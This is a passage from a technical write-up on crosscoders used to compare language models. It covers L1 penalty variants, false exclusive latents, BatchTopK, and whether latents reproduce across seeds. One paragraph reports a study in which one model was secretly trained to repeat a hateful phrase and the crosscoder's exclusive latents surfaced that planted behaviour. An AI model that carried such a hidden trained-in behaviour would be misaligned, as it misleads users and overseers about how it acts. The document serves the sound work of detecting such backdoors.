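Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose that the difficulty comes instead from competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent has twice the summed penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. To make up for this, an exclusive latent must fire more often, which it can do by responding to several unrelated concepts. In the real models they studied, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. The difference also appeared on synthetic data when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true concepts, but not when it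 had 4,096 latents for 450.

As a remedy, they gave about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents identical columns for both models and cut the penalty on these latents to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual amount. These latents absorb activity that the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents then fired less often and were easier to interpret. When one of the models had been secretly trained to repeat a hateful phrase, about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. The remedy keeps the summed L1 penalty, so useful model comparison is possible with that penalty.

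BatchTopK may have the opposite problem of missing real differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that training on a joint loss favours shared latents over exclusive ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model is favoured over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. Their Gemma results also suggest that column length misses some differences. Only 134 BatchTopK latents passed the length cut-off, but 979 had both scaling ratios below 0.4. When they selected latents separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling.

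### A direct comparison of the summed and joined penalties

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained ReLU crosscoders on Pythia-1.4B with each penalty, comparing two layers and also one layer at two points in training. They called a latent exclusive if one of its columns made up less than a tenth of their summed length.

| Inputs | λ | L0, summed | L0, joined | Exclusive, summed | Exclusive, joined |
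|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.001 | 2,708 | 3,045 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.003 | 620 | 1,004 | 7.2% | 0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.010 | 63 | 104 | 1.1% | 0% |
| Step 71,000 and final | 0.001 | 2,433 | 2,766 | 14.1% | 0% |
| Step 71,000 and final | 0.003 | 756 | 1,193 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Step 71,000 and final | 0.010 | 73 | 126 | 0.1% | 0% |

The joined penalty produced no exclusive latents at any setting. Anthropic had reported the same result without giving figures. At the same λ, the joined penalty left more latents active than the summed penalty did, probably because it is about 29 per cent smaller for a latent with two equal columns. This difference in sparsity cannot explain the absence of exclusive latents, because the summed penalty produced some at every L0 from 63 to 2,708.

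The share of exclusive latents falls as λ rises. The worked example suggests the opposite, since a larger λ should remove more weak columns, but competition between latents may matter more than this effect. With a larger λ, each latent must reduce reconstruction error more to offset its penalty, and a latent that helps reconstruct both inputs can do this more easily.

When Delisle and Tan gave the crosscoder two identical inputs, neither penalty produced exclusive latents. An equal penalty for shared and separate latents is evidently not enough to cause decoupling. Splitting a concept uses an extra latent for no gain when the inputs are identical, but it can save a latent when the concept's activity in the two inputs only partly overlaps.

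These runs used a single random seed and do not show which exclusive latents were genuine. A count of zero exclusive latents could also be wrong, if one layer computes something that the other lacks. In the worked example, the joined penalty keeps a true ratio, so it would leave a truly exclusive latent exclusive. But it barely shrinks a column that is much shorter than its partner, so any chance correlation with the other input can keep that column above the cut-off.

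### Which effects need several columns

Freeing the column lengths does not cause these artifacts. The equivalence proof carries over to crosscoders because rescaling a latent divides all its columns by the same number. Requiring ‖d_iᴬ‖ + ‖d_iᴮ‖ = 1 with a plain L1 penalty has the same best solutions as the summed penalty, including those with vanished columns. Requiring the joined column to have length one is likewise equivalent to the joined penalty. A unit-norm crosscoder can therefore preserve the columns' relative lengths if the constraint applies to the latent as a whole.

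The L1 penalty causes the loss of λ/2 even in a dictionary with one decoder column per latent. In a crosscoder with the summed penalty, however, a latent can stay active for one model while its decoder column for the other shrinks to zero. Rescaling after training cannot restore that column, because any multiple of zero is zero. Latent Decoupling splits a latent's columns between two latents, so it cannot occur in a dictionary with one column per latent.

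The false exclusive latents are therefore poor evidence against the norm-weighted penalty in ordinary autoencoders, but they confirm that the penalty causes shrinkage in practice.

### Crosscoders since the discovery of the artifacts

Some later work has dropped the L1 penalty for this reason. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) builds dictionaries shared by four models and gives the summed penalty as an option, but uses BatchTopK throughout. It cites the artifacts described by Minder and colleagues, and adds that BatchTopK gives a steadier number of latents when the models' activations differ in scale.

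Dropping the L1 penalty can make latents less reproducible across training runs. In the middle layers of many language models, most of the variance lies along a single direction, and Delisle and Tan found that TopK autoencoders reconstruct this direction from different latents in each run. In GPT-2, 6.4 per cent of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions reappeared with another seed. Adding an L1 term to the TopK loss raised this to 94.9 per cent, while L0 and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1 per cent. Because the decoder columns had unit norm, several partly aligned latents needed more total activation than a single aligned one, so the L1 term penalised them more.

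Their crosscoders had the same problem. Only about 3 per cent of the 50 most important latents recurred across seeds. Removing the dominant direction from both inputs before training raised this to between 83 and 93 per cent. A list of the most important differences between two models could therefore change with the random seed, even if every column length were accurate.

Column lengths also describe only what a latent adds to each reconstruction. *fmxcoders*, a study of multi-layer dictionaries, found that standard crosscoders spread their column lengths evenly across layers, even though only one or two layers on average effectively determined whether a latent was active. Many of these latents responded to surface patterns such as digits. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows concepts through a language model's training, supplements relative decoder norms with a causal measure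 of how much the model's performance changes when a latent's activation is set to zero at each checkpoint.
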